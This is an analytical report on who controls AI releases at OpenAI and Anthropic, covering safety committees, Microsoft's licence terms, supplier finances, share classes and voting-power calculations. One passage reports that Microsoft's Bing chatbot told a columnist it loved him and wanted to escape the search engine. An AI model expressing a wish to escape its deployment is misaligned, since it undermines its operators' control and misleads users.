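The Safety and Security Committee stays at the Foundation, and the company must give it an effective contractual right to approve actions relating to safety and security. The committee can order the company to reduce a risk, up to halting a release. Its chair cannot be a director of the company but can attend all of the company's board meetings and receives everything the company's directors receive.

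One weak point is that neither the certificate nor OpenAI's public statements define "safety and security" (Bracy, 2026, *We got California to intervene about OpenAI's corporate switch from nonprofit status*; Not For Private Gain). The contract with the committee might define it, but it isn't public. If the company classes a decision as commercial, the ordinary balancing rule applies and shareholders' financial interests count again.

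Directors can also consider money as a means to the mission. A director might sincerely argue that OpenAI would lose its funding if it delayed a release, that a less careful lab would then reach AGI first, and that an early release therefore serves humanity. The rule forbids weighing shareholders' returns for their own sake, but it doesn't forbid this argument. An investor could help make the argument true by making funding conditional on a release.

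The states can enforce these terms, and they can also act under charity law if the Foundation's directors neglect their duties. Disputes over the California agreement go to the Superior Court in San Francisco. Bonta told Fortune (2025) that his office would not oppose the plan in court, but the agreement depends on OpenAI having given him accurate information.

### Stakes and listing plans by December 2026

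The published percentages date from October 2025, and any sale of new shares reduces them. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain (2026) put the Foundation's stake at close to $200 billion, which would be about 23% of OpenAI at its June valuation of $852 billion. This rough calculation suggests that new shares have already diluted the Foundation's stake, though they don't reduce its Class N rights.

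The switch to ordinary shares may not have removed every priority claim either. OpenAI says all stockholders share proportionally in any increase in the company's value. But *OpenAI Officially Forms Delaware Public Benefit Corporation* reports that the company's certificate allows for 5.5 billion shares of preferred stock in several series, alongside 17.9 billion shares of common stock. If the preferred shares carry their usual right to be paid first, some investors are still better protected than others if the company does badly.

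OpenAI filed confidentially in June 2026 to list its shares, according to CBS News' *OpenAI says it filed confidential IPO*. In September, Altman ruled out a listing that year and pointed to the risks of AI, according to The National's *OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO as Sam Altman flags AI safety risks* (2026). He also told Fortune that the company would not rush, Estrada (2026) reports in *OpenAI’s IPO wait grows longer as AI safety fears mount*.

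By December OpenAI expected to list in the first half of 2027. It had also cut its private fundraising target from $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion to no more than $20 billion at $1.25 trillion, because investors showed less interest than it had hoped, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Weak demand gives a company more reason to listen to the investors who remain.

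A stock market listing would not by itself end the Foundation's control, because the California agreement ties that control to holding Class N stock. But investors could sell their shares more easily, and managers would have a daily share price to worry about. Not For Private Gain has asked OpenAI to confirm that the appointment rights and the committee's contract will survive a listing.

### The Foundation's voting power, calculated twice

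Only the Foundation can appoint directors, and it can appoint whomever it likes. Its voting power over appointments is therefore 1 under any index, and every other holder's is 0, however many shares Microsoft buys.

A second calculation removes the Class N stock to show its effect. Suppose that every ordinary share carried one vote in electing directors, a simple majority decided, and the employees and other investors were a very large number of tiny holders with 47% of the votes between them. As before, all the voters line up in random order. If t is the fraction of these tiny holders who stand ahead of Microsoft, the probability that the Foundation also stands ahead of Microsoft is t.

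If the Foundation is ahead, Microsoft is pivotal when the votes before it come to no more than half:

0.26 + 0.47t ≤ 0.5, so t ≤ 0.24/0.47 ≈ 0.51

If the Foundation is behind, Microsoft is pivotal when its own 27% takes the total past half:

0.47t + 0.27 > 0.5, so t > 0.23/0.47 ≈ 0.49

Each case contributes (0.24/0.47)²/2 to the probability, averaged over all values of t, so Microsoft's Shapley value is (0.24/0.47)², or about 26%. Repeating the calculation with the two stakes exchanged gives the Foundation (0.23/0.47)², or about 24%. The ocean has the other 50%.

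| Holder | Shares, October 2025 | Power over appointments | Shapley value if shares were votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Foundation | 26% | 100% | 24% |
| Microsoft | 27% | 0% | 26% |
| Employees and other investors | 47% | 0% | 50% |

Without its special stock, the Foundation would have slightly less power than Microsoft, but Microsoft wouldn't dominate. With a 27% stake, Microsoft would have 37% of the power if all the other shareholders were very small. The Foundation's stake is nearly as large, which lowers Microsoft's share of the power by 11 points.

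The Banzhaf measure gives a much stranger result, in which Microsoft would decide every vote and the Foundation none. If the tiny holders of the remaining 47% split evenly, 23.5% of the votes go each way. Adding Microsoft's 27% makes 50.5%, while adding the Foundation's 26% makes only 49.5%. The result therefore depends on a one-point difference between two rounded figures. In reality, the 47% includes SoftBank and other large investors who could ally with either one, so neither index is very reliable here.

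The one real power shareholders have over the board is to remove directors. According to Not For Private Gain's 2025 statement, this takes a two-thirds vote, and shareholders other than the Foundation cannot remove more than a third of the board in any twelve months. If every ordinary share carries the same vote, removing a director against the Foundation's wishes would take about 90% of the shares it doesn't own. Microsoft would have to agree, because the other shareholders hold only 47% of the total. The Foundation would then appoint the replacement.

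The Foundation's 26% equity stake protects the directors it has chosen from removal. Bracy notes that the Foundation could sell the whole stake and still control the board, which is true of appointments. But if it sold the stake to many small investors, shareholders other than Microsoft would together hold 73%, enough to remove directors without the support of Microsoft or the Foundation. They could then punish directors for delaying a profitable model, even though they couldn't name the successors.

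### Does the overlap between the boards make control nominal?

Critics say the Foundation's control is mostly nominal. Robert Weissman of Public Citizen, a consumer group, called it "illusory," saying there was no evidence that the nonprofit had ever imposed its values on the company, The Philadelphia Inquirer reported in October 2025. Public Citizen's *Letter to AG Bonta and AG Jennings* dates the problem to November 2023, when Altman returned and, in the group's view, OpenAI began operating as a for-profit company.

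The makeup of the two boards weakens the Foundation's oversight of the company. Nine of the Foundation's 11 directors are also directors of the company, according to *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review of the first year. The exceptions are Zico Kolter and Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher who joined in September 2026, about six weeks before the deadline for appointing a second separate director. Removing a company director takes six votes on the Foundation's board if all 11 take part, so Kolter and Christiano would need four of the other nine to vote to remove themselves or a fellow company director.

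The Foundation also seems poorly equipped to check what the company tells it. In September 2026, Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation employed anyone to oversee the company, and the Foundation still had no chief executive. At the trial in Musk's lawsuit, Taylor, who chairs both boards, described the nonprofit as a "grantmaking organization" and the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

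However, Kolter's testimony in May 2026 contradicts a literal reading of Weissman's claim. He said the safety committee had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed and had met no resistance. The overlap also does not create the usual conflict of duties on safety questions. A director who sits on two boards normally has different duties to each, but here the rules require both boards to consider only the mission. The conflict is greater over matters that may or may not count as safety, such as lobbying or the pace of spending.

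Directors' personal interests are a more serious worry than their formal duties. Altman and another director, Adam D'Angelo, own shares in the chip company Cerebras, which signed a $20 billion contract with OpenAI about two months after the restructuring. Two directors who joined in July 2026, David Vélez and Robin Vince, run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Directors with such interests might well find it easier to approve a release than to stop one.

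None of this gives investors control. The nine directors are appointed by a board on which they hold a majority, so neither Microsoft nor SoftBank can appoint or replace them. Not For Private Gain reached a similar conclusion in a footnote to its 2025 statement, which said that if most of the directors were loyal mainly to the company, the Foundation's powers would chiefly strengthen those directors against large shareholders such as Microsoft. The overlap weakens the Foundation as a check on OpenAI's management, but investors benefit only when management already shares their aims or expects to need their money.

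## Microsoft's contract with OpenAI, and the suppliers that followed

Microsoft cannot appoint or remove OpenAI's directors, so its legal rights over OpenAI's models come from a commercial contract. Nadella testified at the trial in Musk's lawsuit that the contract gave Microsoft rights to OpenAI's intellectual property but no control over the company (Waters, 2026, *Nadella's Courtroom Defense Highlights Microsoft's Deep Stake in OpenAI Amid Musk Lawsuit*). Even without control of a lab, a partner with a licence to a model may be able to undo the lab's decision to hold it back for safety reasons by releasing the model itself.

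Quartz (2026) reports that Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023, and that each investment came with technology terms. The companies rewrote those terms in October 2025 and again in April 2026. The table's entries for the two rewrites are based on the summaries that OpenAI (2025) and Microsoft (2026) published.

| Subject | Before October 2025 | October 2025 | April 2026 |
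|---|---|---|---|
| Cloud hosting | Azure only, until January 2025 | API products on Azure only, other products on any cloud | New products on Azure first, all products on any cloud |
| New computing capacity | Microsoft had first refusal from January 2025 | First refusal ended | No first refusal |
| Licence to models and products | Exclusive, for technology short of AGI | Exclusive until AGI, and continuing through 2032 | Non-exclusive, through 2032 |
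| Licence to research methods | Included in the exchange of know-how | Until a panel verifies AGI, or through 2030 | Not mentioned |
| Revenue share from OpenAI | Paid to Microsoft | Until a panel verifies AGI | Through 2030, up to a cap |
| Declaring AGI | OpenAI decides alone | OpenAI declares, a panel verifies | No effect on the revenue share |

### Cloud exclusivity and first refusal

When OpenAI could use only Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, Microsoft could in practice have stopped a release by declining to run the model. But refusing might have breached the contract, and Microsoft would have lost a model it also wanted to sell.

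In January 2025 a right of first refusal replaced Microsoft's exclusivity for new capacity, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before buying from anyone else. If Microsoft declined, OpenAI could use another supplier, so Microsoft could not use the right to block a model. The right may still have made it harder for OpenAI to find other suppliers, because a rival has less reason to prepare an offer if Microsoft can take the business. Microsoft gave up the right in October 2025, when OpenAI agreed to buy another $250 billion of Azure services.

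OpenAI's API, which other companies use to build its models into their own software, stayed tied to Azure for longer. In a joint statement in February 2026, OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft confirmed that Azure was still the only cloud for "stateless" API calls, which a model answers without remembering earlier ones. On the same day, OpenAI announced a deal with Amazon for a "stateful" service, in which AI agents keep a memory of their work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the Amazon deal but took no legal action, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026), and two months later it agreed to let OpenAI sell everything on any cloud.

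OpenAI's products must still launch first on Azure, unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to. Microsoft therefore can't block a release by refusing to host it. The published summary gives no deadline for Microsoft to decide, so it might be able to delay a release briefly.

Under the October 2025 agreement, OpenAI is "now able to release open weight models" that meet certain capability criteria. Anyone can download such a model and run it without the lab's help. The wording suggests that OpenAI had previously needed Microsoft's permission for at least some of these releases. If so, Microsoft could block them, presumably to protect the value of its exclusive licence. This veto may also have favoured caution, because a lab cannot recall a model that people have downloaded.

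None of the cloud terms could force OpenAI to release anything.

### A share of revenue and a voice in major decisions

OpenAI pays Microsoft 20% of its revenue, according to *OpenAI ends its exclusive partnership with Microsoft*. These payments are capped at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information cited by GeekWire. At 20%, OpenAI would reach that cap after $190 billion in revenue.

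The cap affects how much Microsoft loses from a delay. Suppose withholding a model costs OpenAI $5 billion in sales. If OpenAI wouldn't reach the cap by the end of 2030, Microsoft loses $1 billion. If OpenAI is going to reach it anyway, Microsoft gets the same total somewhat later. The revenue share gives Microsoft no right to stop or demand a release, and little reason to want a release once OpenAI can easily reach the cap.

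Cloud sales are a stronger reason. Prior (2026) reports that Microsoft recorded $24.1 billion in revenue from OpenAI in the year to June 2026, including the revenue share, and that OpenAI owed it another $6.0 billion at the end of that year. *Bigger than Bing or Xbox* (Bishop, 2026) reports that the revenue was $10 billion in the following quarter, about 11% of Microsoft's total and more than it earned from Xbox. Microsoft therefore has good reason to want OpenAI to keep growing. It would also lose much more by cutting OpenAI off than it would have in 2023, so a threat to do so would be less credible.

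Microsoft's earlier agreements also gave it the right to participate in "major decisions" that affected its sale of the technology, as the Piedmont Exedra reported from the trial. Withholding a model would affect those sales, so Microsoft could reasonably ask to take part in that decision, though a right to participate is weaker than a right to approve.

### Could Microsoft release a model that OpenAI withheld?

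Nadella testified that Microsoft could not afford to build separate supercomputers for itself and OpenAI. By choosing OpenAI, Microsoft was "taking a massive dependency" on another company's research, and he wanted guaranteed access to the results. In an April 2022 internal email, he wrote that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM while OpenAI became the next Microsoft. IBM had let Microsoft supply the operating system for its personal computers, and Microsoft ended up with the more valuable business.

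The licence let Microsoft build and sell products based on OpenAI's models. OpenAI always kept the right to sell its own technology, so even an exclusive licence did not let Microsoft stop OpenAI's releases. Microsoft also could not use the licence to make OpenAI launch a product, though it may not need OpenAI to launch anything, because the licence lets it release its own products based on the models.

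OpenAI finished GPT-6.1 Astra but withheld it over safety. Whether Microsoft could release such a model would depend on the licence's scope, Microsoft's access to the model, and any safety conditions.

The published terms don't settle whether the licence covers a withheld model. Under the October 2025 agreement, Microsoft's rights to models and products run through 2032. Its rights to research, which includes models meant only for internal use or research, end earlier. OpenAI could argue that a model becomes research once OpenAI cancels its release, and Microsoft could answer that OpenAI still built it to sell. Even if the model counts as research, Microsoft had some rights to it under the 2025 terms, but the published terms don't specify whether these include putting it in a product.

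Microsoft would also need the model's weights, the numbers that a model learns in training and that a computer needs to run it. According to the Lokmat Times, the Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that a few teams at Microsoft had access to OpenAI's code and weights, while most did not. The 2025 agreement confirms that Microsoft has rights to weights and to the code for running and adapting models. Microsoft also had the right to place 20 full-time employees at OpenAI, and in future it may place one for every ten OpenAI employees. At OpenAI's size in November 2023, that would have been 77 people. OpenAI would find it hard to hide a finished model from that many Microsoft employees, and they could help Microsoft run it without OpenAI's support.

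OpenAI can now train on other companies' computers, so a new model may never be in a Microsoft data centre. If OpenAI refused to hand over the weights, Microsoft would have to sue or negotiate, and either could take months.

The only safety condition in the published summary of the terms is that Microsoft's rights to models beyond AGI come "with appropriate safety guardrails". The summary doesn't specify who decides what is appropriate. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt an OpenAI release, but Microsoft is not a party to the agreement with California that protects this power. The committee could perhaps order OpenAI to withhold the weights from Microsoft, but OpenAI might then have to breach either the order or its contract with Microsoft.

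Microsoft would also have reasons to hold back. It would be responsible for any harm, and because it is OpenAI's largest outside shareholder, a scandal would hurt both its own business and the value of its stake. It would probably also lose OpenAI's cooperation on the next model. These risks make an open release against OpenAI's wishes unlikely if OpenAI considers the model truly dangerous. They would deter Microsoft much less if the two companies only disagreed about how much more testing a useful product needs.

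Microsoft can also train its own models with OpenAI's technology. The 2025 agreement allowed it to pursue AGI alone or with other companies, but limited its computing power if it used OpenAI's technology to get there first. OpenAI said this limit was far above the size of the systems then used to train leading models. If a lab slows down for safety, its own methods may therefore help a partner continue.

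### The Deployment Safety Board and the test in India

OpenAI and Microsoft set up a joint Deployment Safety Board in 2021 to review powerful models before either company released them. Microsoft described the process in a paper for Britain's AI Safety Summit in 2023. A model that crossed an agreed capability threshold had to go to the board before its first release or its use in a product. Staff documented how they had looked for, measured and reduced risks, and could include results from outside testers. Microsoft then ran a separate review of its own product.

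In principle, the board gave Microsoft and OpenAI each a chance to object to the other's releases. Microsoft doesn't explain in its description what would happen if the two disagreed, so an objection may not have been binding.

In April 2026 The New Yorker reported that Microsoft had quietly tested GPT-4 on Bing users in India in 2022 without the board's clearance, according to Madhyamam's *India was first GPT-4 test market without users knowing, report claims*. OpenAI had reportedly advised against the test. The reporters, Ronan Farrow and Andrew Marantz, drew on more than 100 interviews and on internal documents.

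Older evidence supports part of this account. In February 2023, Windows Central's *Microsoft rolled out its deranged Bing Chat AI in India* traced public testing of the chatbot, then known as Sydney, to November 2022 and found that users had already run into problems. Fortune (2023) reported that people in India seemed to have encountered it months before its launch. Users' complaints show that Microsoft was testing a chatbot, but not which model it used or whether the safety board had approved it.

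According to Windows Central, another report of the test also alleged that Altman had failed to share information about it, and OpenAI's lead counsel disputed the allegations. Microsoft said in 2023 that it had assessed the chatbot's technology thoroughly before release. Semafor quotes Brad Smith describing work by researchers, policy experts and engineers to study possible harms. Microsoft's summit paper says the joint board had reviewed GPT-4. Both of Microsoft's statements could be true even if The New Yorker is right, because the review could have happened between the test in India and the wider launch.

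Microsoft launched its GPT-4 chatbot in Bing in February 2023, about five weeks before OpenAI released GPT-4 under its own name. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed in The Siasat Daily's *OpenAI warned Microsoft to go slow on integrating its AI into Bing*, OpenAI had warned that it might take time to reduce inaccurate and strange answers, and Microsoft went ahead anyway. Within days of the launch, the chatbot told a New York Times columnist that it loved him and wanted to escape the search engine. Microsoft then limited the length of conversations.

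The launch shows that a partner with a licence can move faster than the lab advises, even without a vote on the lab's board. OpenAI had licensed the technology and, on these accounts, warned Microsoft but didn't forbid the launch, so this isn't an example of Microsoft overriding a refusal. If The New Yorker's account is correct, the India test was more serious, because Microsoft ignored a safeguard it had helped design. Unless a review board controls access to the model, it can't stop a release that nobody submits to it.

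### The clause about artificial general intelligence

Microsoft's original licence could have excluded OpenAI's most powerful models. In 2019 OpenAI announced that it would license some of its "pre-AGI technologies" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). OpenAI's charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. According to Nadella's testimony, Microsoft's initial agreements gave it no interest in technology beyond that point.

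The 2023 agreement reportedly had a more concrete test. Willison cites a report by The Information that OpenAI would be considered to have reached AGI only once it had systems that could generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion.

OpenAI alone could decide when it had reached AGI, so its directors could have tried to keep a dangerous system from Microsoft by declaring it AGI. This was a clumsy safeguard because it did not cover dangerous models that fell short of AGI, and because under the financial test the directors would have had to argue that a system too risky to release could earn $100 billion.

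The clause worked better as a threat in negotiations. Microsoft reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI too early (Fortune, 2025), and Windows Central mentions claims that OpenAI considered doing so based on an AI coding agent. Such a declaration would have served to escape a commercial contract, whatever the directors said about safety.

In October 2025 Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that an independent expert panel would have to verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had reached AGI. OpenAI could no longer end Microsoft's rights on its own judgment, and the panel could act only after OpenAI made a declaration.

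The longer licence changed the balance of control between Microsoft and OpenAI more than the panel did. An AGI declaration confirmed by the panel would have ended the revenue share, the exclusive rights and the licence to research methods, but Microsoft would have kept its rights to OpenAI's models, including the most powerful ones, through 2032. OpenAI's board could therefore no longer have used the clause as a safeguard to keep those models from Microsoft, even if it had been completely free to declare AGI.

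*OpenAI has an AGI problem* suggests that Microsoft won these terms in return for approving the restructuring. If so, its veto over OpenAI's structure brought it more rights to the models. Microsoft also made concessions, including giving up its right of first refusal.

Under the April 2026 amendment, Microsoft's licence is no longer exclusive, and the revenue share continues "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison and Directions on Microsoft both conclude that the AGI clause no longer applies. They are clearly right about the revenue share, but the research licence may still depend on the panel, because the April summary neither renews nor cancels that condition.

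Under the old clause, Microsoft would lose its rights when AGI arrived, so it had a financial reason to want AGI to arrive late. Microsoft can now use whatever OpenAI builds through 2032, so it benefits from faster progress.

### OpenAI's other suppliers and investors

Since 2025 OpenAI has made large agreements with several other companies. The table shows the terms as announced, and some plans may have changed since. A gigawatt measures the electrical power that a group of data centres can use.

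| Company | What OpenAI agreed or planned to buy | Investment or shares |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Reportedly about $300 billion of capacity over roughly five years | None announced |
| Nvidia | At least 10 gigawatts of systems | Planned to invest up to $100 billion in OpenAI, in stages |
| AMD | 6 gigawatts of chips | Gave OpenAI the right to acquire up to 160 million AMD shares |
| Amazon | $138 billion of cloud services, in two contracts | Invested $50 billion in OpenAI |
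| SoftBank | Partner in building data centres | Committed up to $40 billion in March 2025, partly from other investors |

Amazon is both an investor in OpenAI and a supplier to it. *OpenAI and Amazon announce strategic partnership* (OpenAI, 2026) described an initial investment of $15 billion, with another $35 billion to follow "when certain conditions are met", but did not specify the conditions. OpenAI also added $100 billion over eight years to an existing $38 billion contract and promised to use about 2 gigawatts of Trainium, Amazon's own AI chip. Amazon could therefore expect OpenAI to spend $138 billion, nearly three times the $50 billion Amazon would invest if the conditions were met.

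Until Amazon paid the remaining $35 billion, OpenAI had a reason to avoid anything that might put the conditions for that payment at risk. Amazon had completed the investment by the end of July 2026 and held a stake of roughly 5%, according to Insider Monkey's *Amazon (AMZN) Paid $50 Billion for OpenAI*, which cites the Financial Times. Amazon can no longer withhold that money, but it can decline to invest again.

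*OpenAI Tracks Agent States on AWS* reports that Nvidia and SoftBank joined Amazon in the same funding round, which raised $110 billion at a valuation of $730 billion. Under its 2025 plan, Nvidia would have invested as OpenAI put each gigawatt of Nvidia's systems into use, which would have tied the funding to the speed of construction. Delaying a model would have affected the funding only indirectly, if OpenAI then earned too little to keep building.

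AMD, by contrast, gives shares to OpenAI, its customer. OpenAI earns them in steps as it buys chips and as AMD's share price rises. If OpenAI cut its purchases, it would receive the shares more slowly, but the agreement gives AMD no say in OpenAI's affairs.

None of these companies can appoint an OpenAI director. Some may have protective provisions, but OpenAI filed for its listing confidentially, so the public can't yet check a prospectus for them.

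### Less dependence on each supplier, more fixed costs

In 2023 Microsoft could have shut down all of OpenAI's computers. Today OpenAI could move some of its work if a supplier withheld capacity, which makes it harder for any one supplier to force concessions. The Amazon deal is some evidence that Microsoft's leverage has weakened. OpenAI signed it although Microsoft seemed to object, and Microsoft then loosened its own contract with OpenAI instead of going to court.

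A lab with four cloud providers may still depend on one chip designer, because several clouds buy most of their AI chips from Nvidia. Using Trainium or AMD chips reduces that risk more than adding another cloud that runs on Nvidia chips.

But spreading purchases across suppliers doesn't reduce the total bill. The announced figures for Azure, Oracle and Amazon alone total $688 billion. If OpenAI must pay most of this whether or not it uses the capacity, each lost sale does it more financial harm.

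Suppose a lab earns 100 a year, spends 80 on computing and 15 on everything else, and makes a profit of 5. A safety delay then costs it a tenth of its revenue.

| | No delay | Delay, computing costs fall with sales | Delay, computing costs fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 100 | 90 | 90 |
| Computing | 80 | 72 | 80 |
| Other costs | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Profit or loss | 5 | 3 | −5 |

If costs are flexible, the delay reduces profit by 2, and the lab can pay for it alone. If costs are fixed, the same delay reduces profit by 10, and the lab must find 5 from savings or investors. No supplier has to threaten the lab or even know about the delay, because managers can work out the cost themselves. This pressure grows with each new contract, even as each supplier's own threats become weaker.

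The example exaggerates the pressure somewhat, because a lab can use idle computers to train its next model or run more safety tests, and it can keep selling its current models. OpenAI withheld GPT-6.1 Astra after signing all of these agreements, so the payments did not make a delay impossible. They would matter more if the delay were longer or if customers were leaving for a competitor's better model.

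Large debts also give OpenAI some bargaining power over its suppliers. A supplier that has built data centres for OpenAI may not find another tenant of that size, so if OpenAI can't pay, the supplier might rather postpone a bill than lose the customer. OpenAI could then ask for more time to pay during a safety delay. But several of these suppliers also own OpenAI shares and will decide whether to invest in its next funding round.

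## Anthropic's share classes and its trust

A trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors and the co-founders' votes decide the other three seats, whereas one nonprofit appoints every director at OpenAI. Amazon and Google, Anthropic's largest outside investors, elect none of its directors. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), citing the final prospectus, reports that Amazon owned 14.6% of Anthropic's stock after the November 2026 listing and Google owned 13.4%. The underwriters' extra shares then diluted both stakes slightly.

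### Five classes of stock

Anthropic separates voting power from financial stakes by issuing five classes of stock. The table is based on Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the first public version of its prospectus.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, co-founders and others | One per share | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires | Yes, the same as Class A |
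| F | A company that belongs to the seven co-founders | 50.1% of general votes | No |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes four directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | No |

General votes cover matters that go to shareholders as a whole, including the three board seats that the trust doesn't fill. Class A holders together have 49.9% of these votes, however many shares exist. Anthropic can therefore sell more Class A stock without weakening the founders' majority, as Popular AI (2026) points out in *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude*. In its prospectus, Anthropic warns buyers of Class A stock that their votes will seldom change a result.

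Many technology founders keep control through special shares. According to Lichtenberg (2026), in *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*, 15 of the 31 technology companies that went public in the United States in 2025 had more than one class of stock. Anthropic's founders stand out because they own so little of their company. Each of the seven has about 240 million Class A shares, and together they own about 10% of the company. This assumes roughly 17 billion shares in total, since the company's Public Benefit Fund received 846.8 million Class N shares, or about 5% of all the stock. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their equity, which would leave them with about 2% of the company but a majority of the general votes.

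Class E has the narrowest role. A month before the filing, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described a plan to use employees' shares to break ties on some corporate issues.

### The trust and its trustees

The law on public benefit corporations doesn't make directors answer to the public. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* gives this as the reason for creating the trust. To keep their seats, directors elected by the trust must satisfy trustees who gain nothing from a profitable release.

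The trustees work only through the board. They can replace their four directors and give advice, but the prospectus denies them any authority over daily management or strategy, as Popular AI notes. A trustee who opposed a model's release would have to persuade the directors to stop it, or persuade fellow trustees to elect directors who would.

Four of the five trustee seats were filled at the time of the listing. Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs the Clinton Health Access Initiative, chairs the trust. The others are Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank; Ben Bernanke, a former chair of the US Federal Reserve; and Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, by the blogger Mowshowitz (2026), describes the trust as a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The trustees' careers support that description. They may be good at judging whether managers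 are behaving responsibly, but they would need help to judge a disputed safety test.

Sitting trustees choose new ones by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. With one seat empty, any two of the four trustees can block an appointment. Zinner reports that the trustees must notify the board's nominating and governance committee before appointing anyone. Daniela Amodei sits on that committee, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, so at least one founder hears about an appointment in advance, though the notice doesn't give her a veto.

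### The seat that investors lost

Before the listing, outside investors had their own director. When loops described the board in October 2026, holders of voting preferred stock had elected Yasmin Razavi, and common shareholders had elected Dario and Daniela Amodei. The trust had elected Netflix co-founder Reed Hastings; Chris Liddell, a former White House official; and Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis. The trust's fourth seat had been empty since Jay Kreps resigned in May.

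Razavi had one of six votes and some influence over new stock. If Anthropic issued certain kinds of shares without her approval, such as those for a new employee option plan, existing investors gained protection against dilution. Neither right let her stop or force the release of a model.

Since the listing, the board seat that investors used to fill has been one of three filled by the general vote, which the founders control through their share. Investors can still have a sympathetic director if the founders want one, but they have lost the right to appoint someone who sees the directors' papers and hears about a delay before the public does.

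### Voting power with and without Class F

As long as the founders agree on how to vote their Class F shares, they decide every general vote that needs a simple majority. As a bloc, they have a voting power index of 1, and everyone else has an index of 0. Public shareholders can vote but cannot change the result, and Amazon and Google have no vote.

To see how much the share classes matter, suppose that Class F did not exist and every Class A or Class N share carried one vote. Treat all holders other than Amazon and Google as an ocean of tiny ones. If one large holder has a stake a and the other has b, and together they hold less than half, the method used for OpenAI's shareholders gives:

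Shapley value of the first holder = [(1/2 − b)² − (1/2 − a − b)²] / (1 − a − b)²

For Amazon, a is 0.146 and b is 0.134, so the result is (0.366² − 0.22²) / 0.72², or about 17%.

| Holder | Share of stock | Power in general votes now | Shapley value if every share had a vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders' Class F share | 0% | 100% | None |
| Amazon | 14.6% | 0% | 17% |
| Google | 13.4% | 0% | 15% |
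| All other holders | 72.0% | 0% | 69% |

If Amazon and Google always voted together, their 28% would give them 39% of the power. That is a strong position, but they would still need some other shareholders' support. The 39% figure is somewhat too high, because the founders' 10% would be another large block if they voted together.

If an unaffiliated investor bought Amazon's entire stake and the shares became Class A, the investor would have at least 18% of the Class A votes, because Class N stock makes up at least a third of the company. The investor would still have no power over a general vote unless the founders disagreed with each other.

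### When the founders disagree

The seven members of the company that holds Class F are Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Christopher Olah. If most of the remaining members cannot agree on how to vote, the Class F votes divide in the same proportion as the Class A votes. For example, if Class A votes divide 60 to 40, so do the Class F votes, and the majority of Class A wins.

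Seven people who all vote yes or no cannot tie, but six can. If six founders remain, four of them make a majority. If each voted by coin toss, they would split three against three in 20 of the 64 equally likely results, a 31% chance of a tie. With five founders the chance would be zero, and with four it would be 6/16, or 38%.

Coin tosses are a poor model of how people who founded a company together vote. If the Amodeis, who are siblings, always voted the same way and the other four founders voted at random, the six would tie only if exactly one of the four joined them, which has a probability of 4/16, or 25%. The founders probably agree on most routine questions, so ties should be far rarer than that across all votes. But a question that divides Class A holders may divide the founders too, so a tie is most likely when the stakes are high.

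In a tie, ordinary investors would decide a general vote for the first time. The founders would also vote their own Class A shares, about 15% of the class. Amazon and Google would still have no say, and the trust would still elect its four directors.

Lichtenberg reports that Class F disappears if, for 90 days, fewer than three of the seven founders remain members. Class A holders would then elect the three directors whom the founders now choose. The board would also divide into three groups with three-year terms, according to KSL, so a dissatisfied majority of shareholders might need several annual elections to replace all three directors. Even then, they would have only three of the seven seats. This is why Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have left.

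### Four trust seats against three

The trust elects four of the board's seven directors. If those four always voted together, the other three could never outvote them.

Zinner notes that one of the trust's four seats needs an additional approval, which can go to an employee vote. A director who needs support from outside the trust may be less attached to the trustees than the other three are. If this director votes independently, the board has blocs of 3, 3 and 1 votes, and a decision takes 4. No bloc can win alone, but any two can win together, so each bloc, including the single director, has a third of the power under both the Shapley-Shubik and the Banzhaf index.

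However, the trustees cannot tell the four directors they elect how to vote, though they can remove them. It is also hard to predict a particular vote from a director's background, as Ilya Sutskever's change of sides at OpenAI in 2023 showed.

How united each side is can matter more than how many seats it has. If the three directors elected by the founders' vote agree and the trust's four directors decide separately, the three need only one of the four to join them. If each of the four decided by coin toss, at least one would join them in 15 cases out of 16. The table shows the Shapley-Shubik index under different assumptions.

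| How the directors vote | Trust's four seats | Other three seats |
|---|---|---|
| As two blocs, 4 and 3 | 100% | 0% |
| As blocs of 3, 3 and 1 | 67%, half of it for the independent director | 33% |
| The other three as a bloc, the trust's four separately | 40% | 60% |
| All seven separately | 57% | 43% |

The third row may be closer to reality than the first. The Amodeis run the company together, while the trust's known directors come from entertainment, government and medicine and have other demands on their time. Under Aghion and Tirole's theory of authority, directors in that position tend to approve what well-informed managers recommend. But two of the trust's directors, Liddell and Narasimhan, made up the board's safety and risk committee in October and could ask for test results directly. Outsiders still cannot tell from the seat count whether the four would unite against a chief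 executive who wanted to release a model.

An empty seat weakens the trust further. Under the charter that loops described, the chief executive broke ties, so with six directors Dario Amodei in effect had two votes out of seven. On the Shapley-Shubik index, that gave him a third of the voting power and each of the other five directors 13%. If the trust's three directors had voted against him and the other two had voted with him, he would have won every time. The trustees could correct this by filling the seat.

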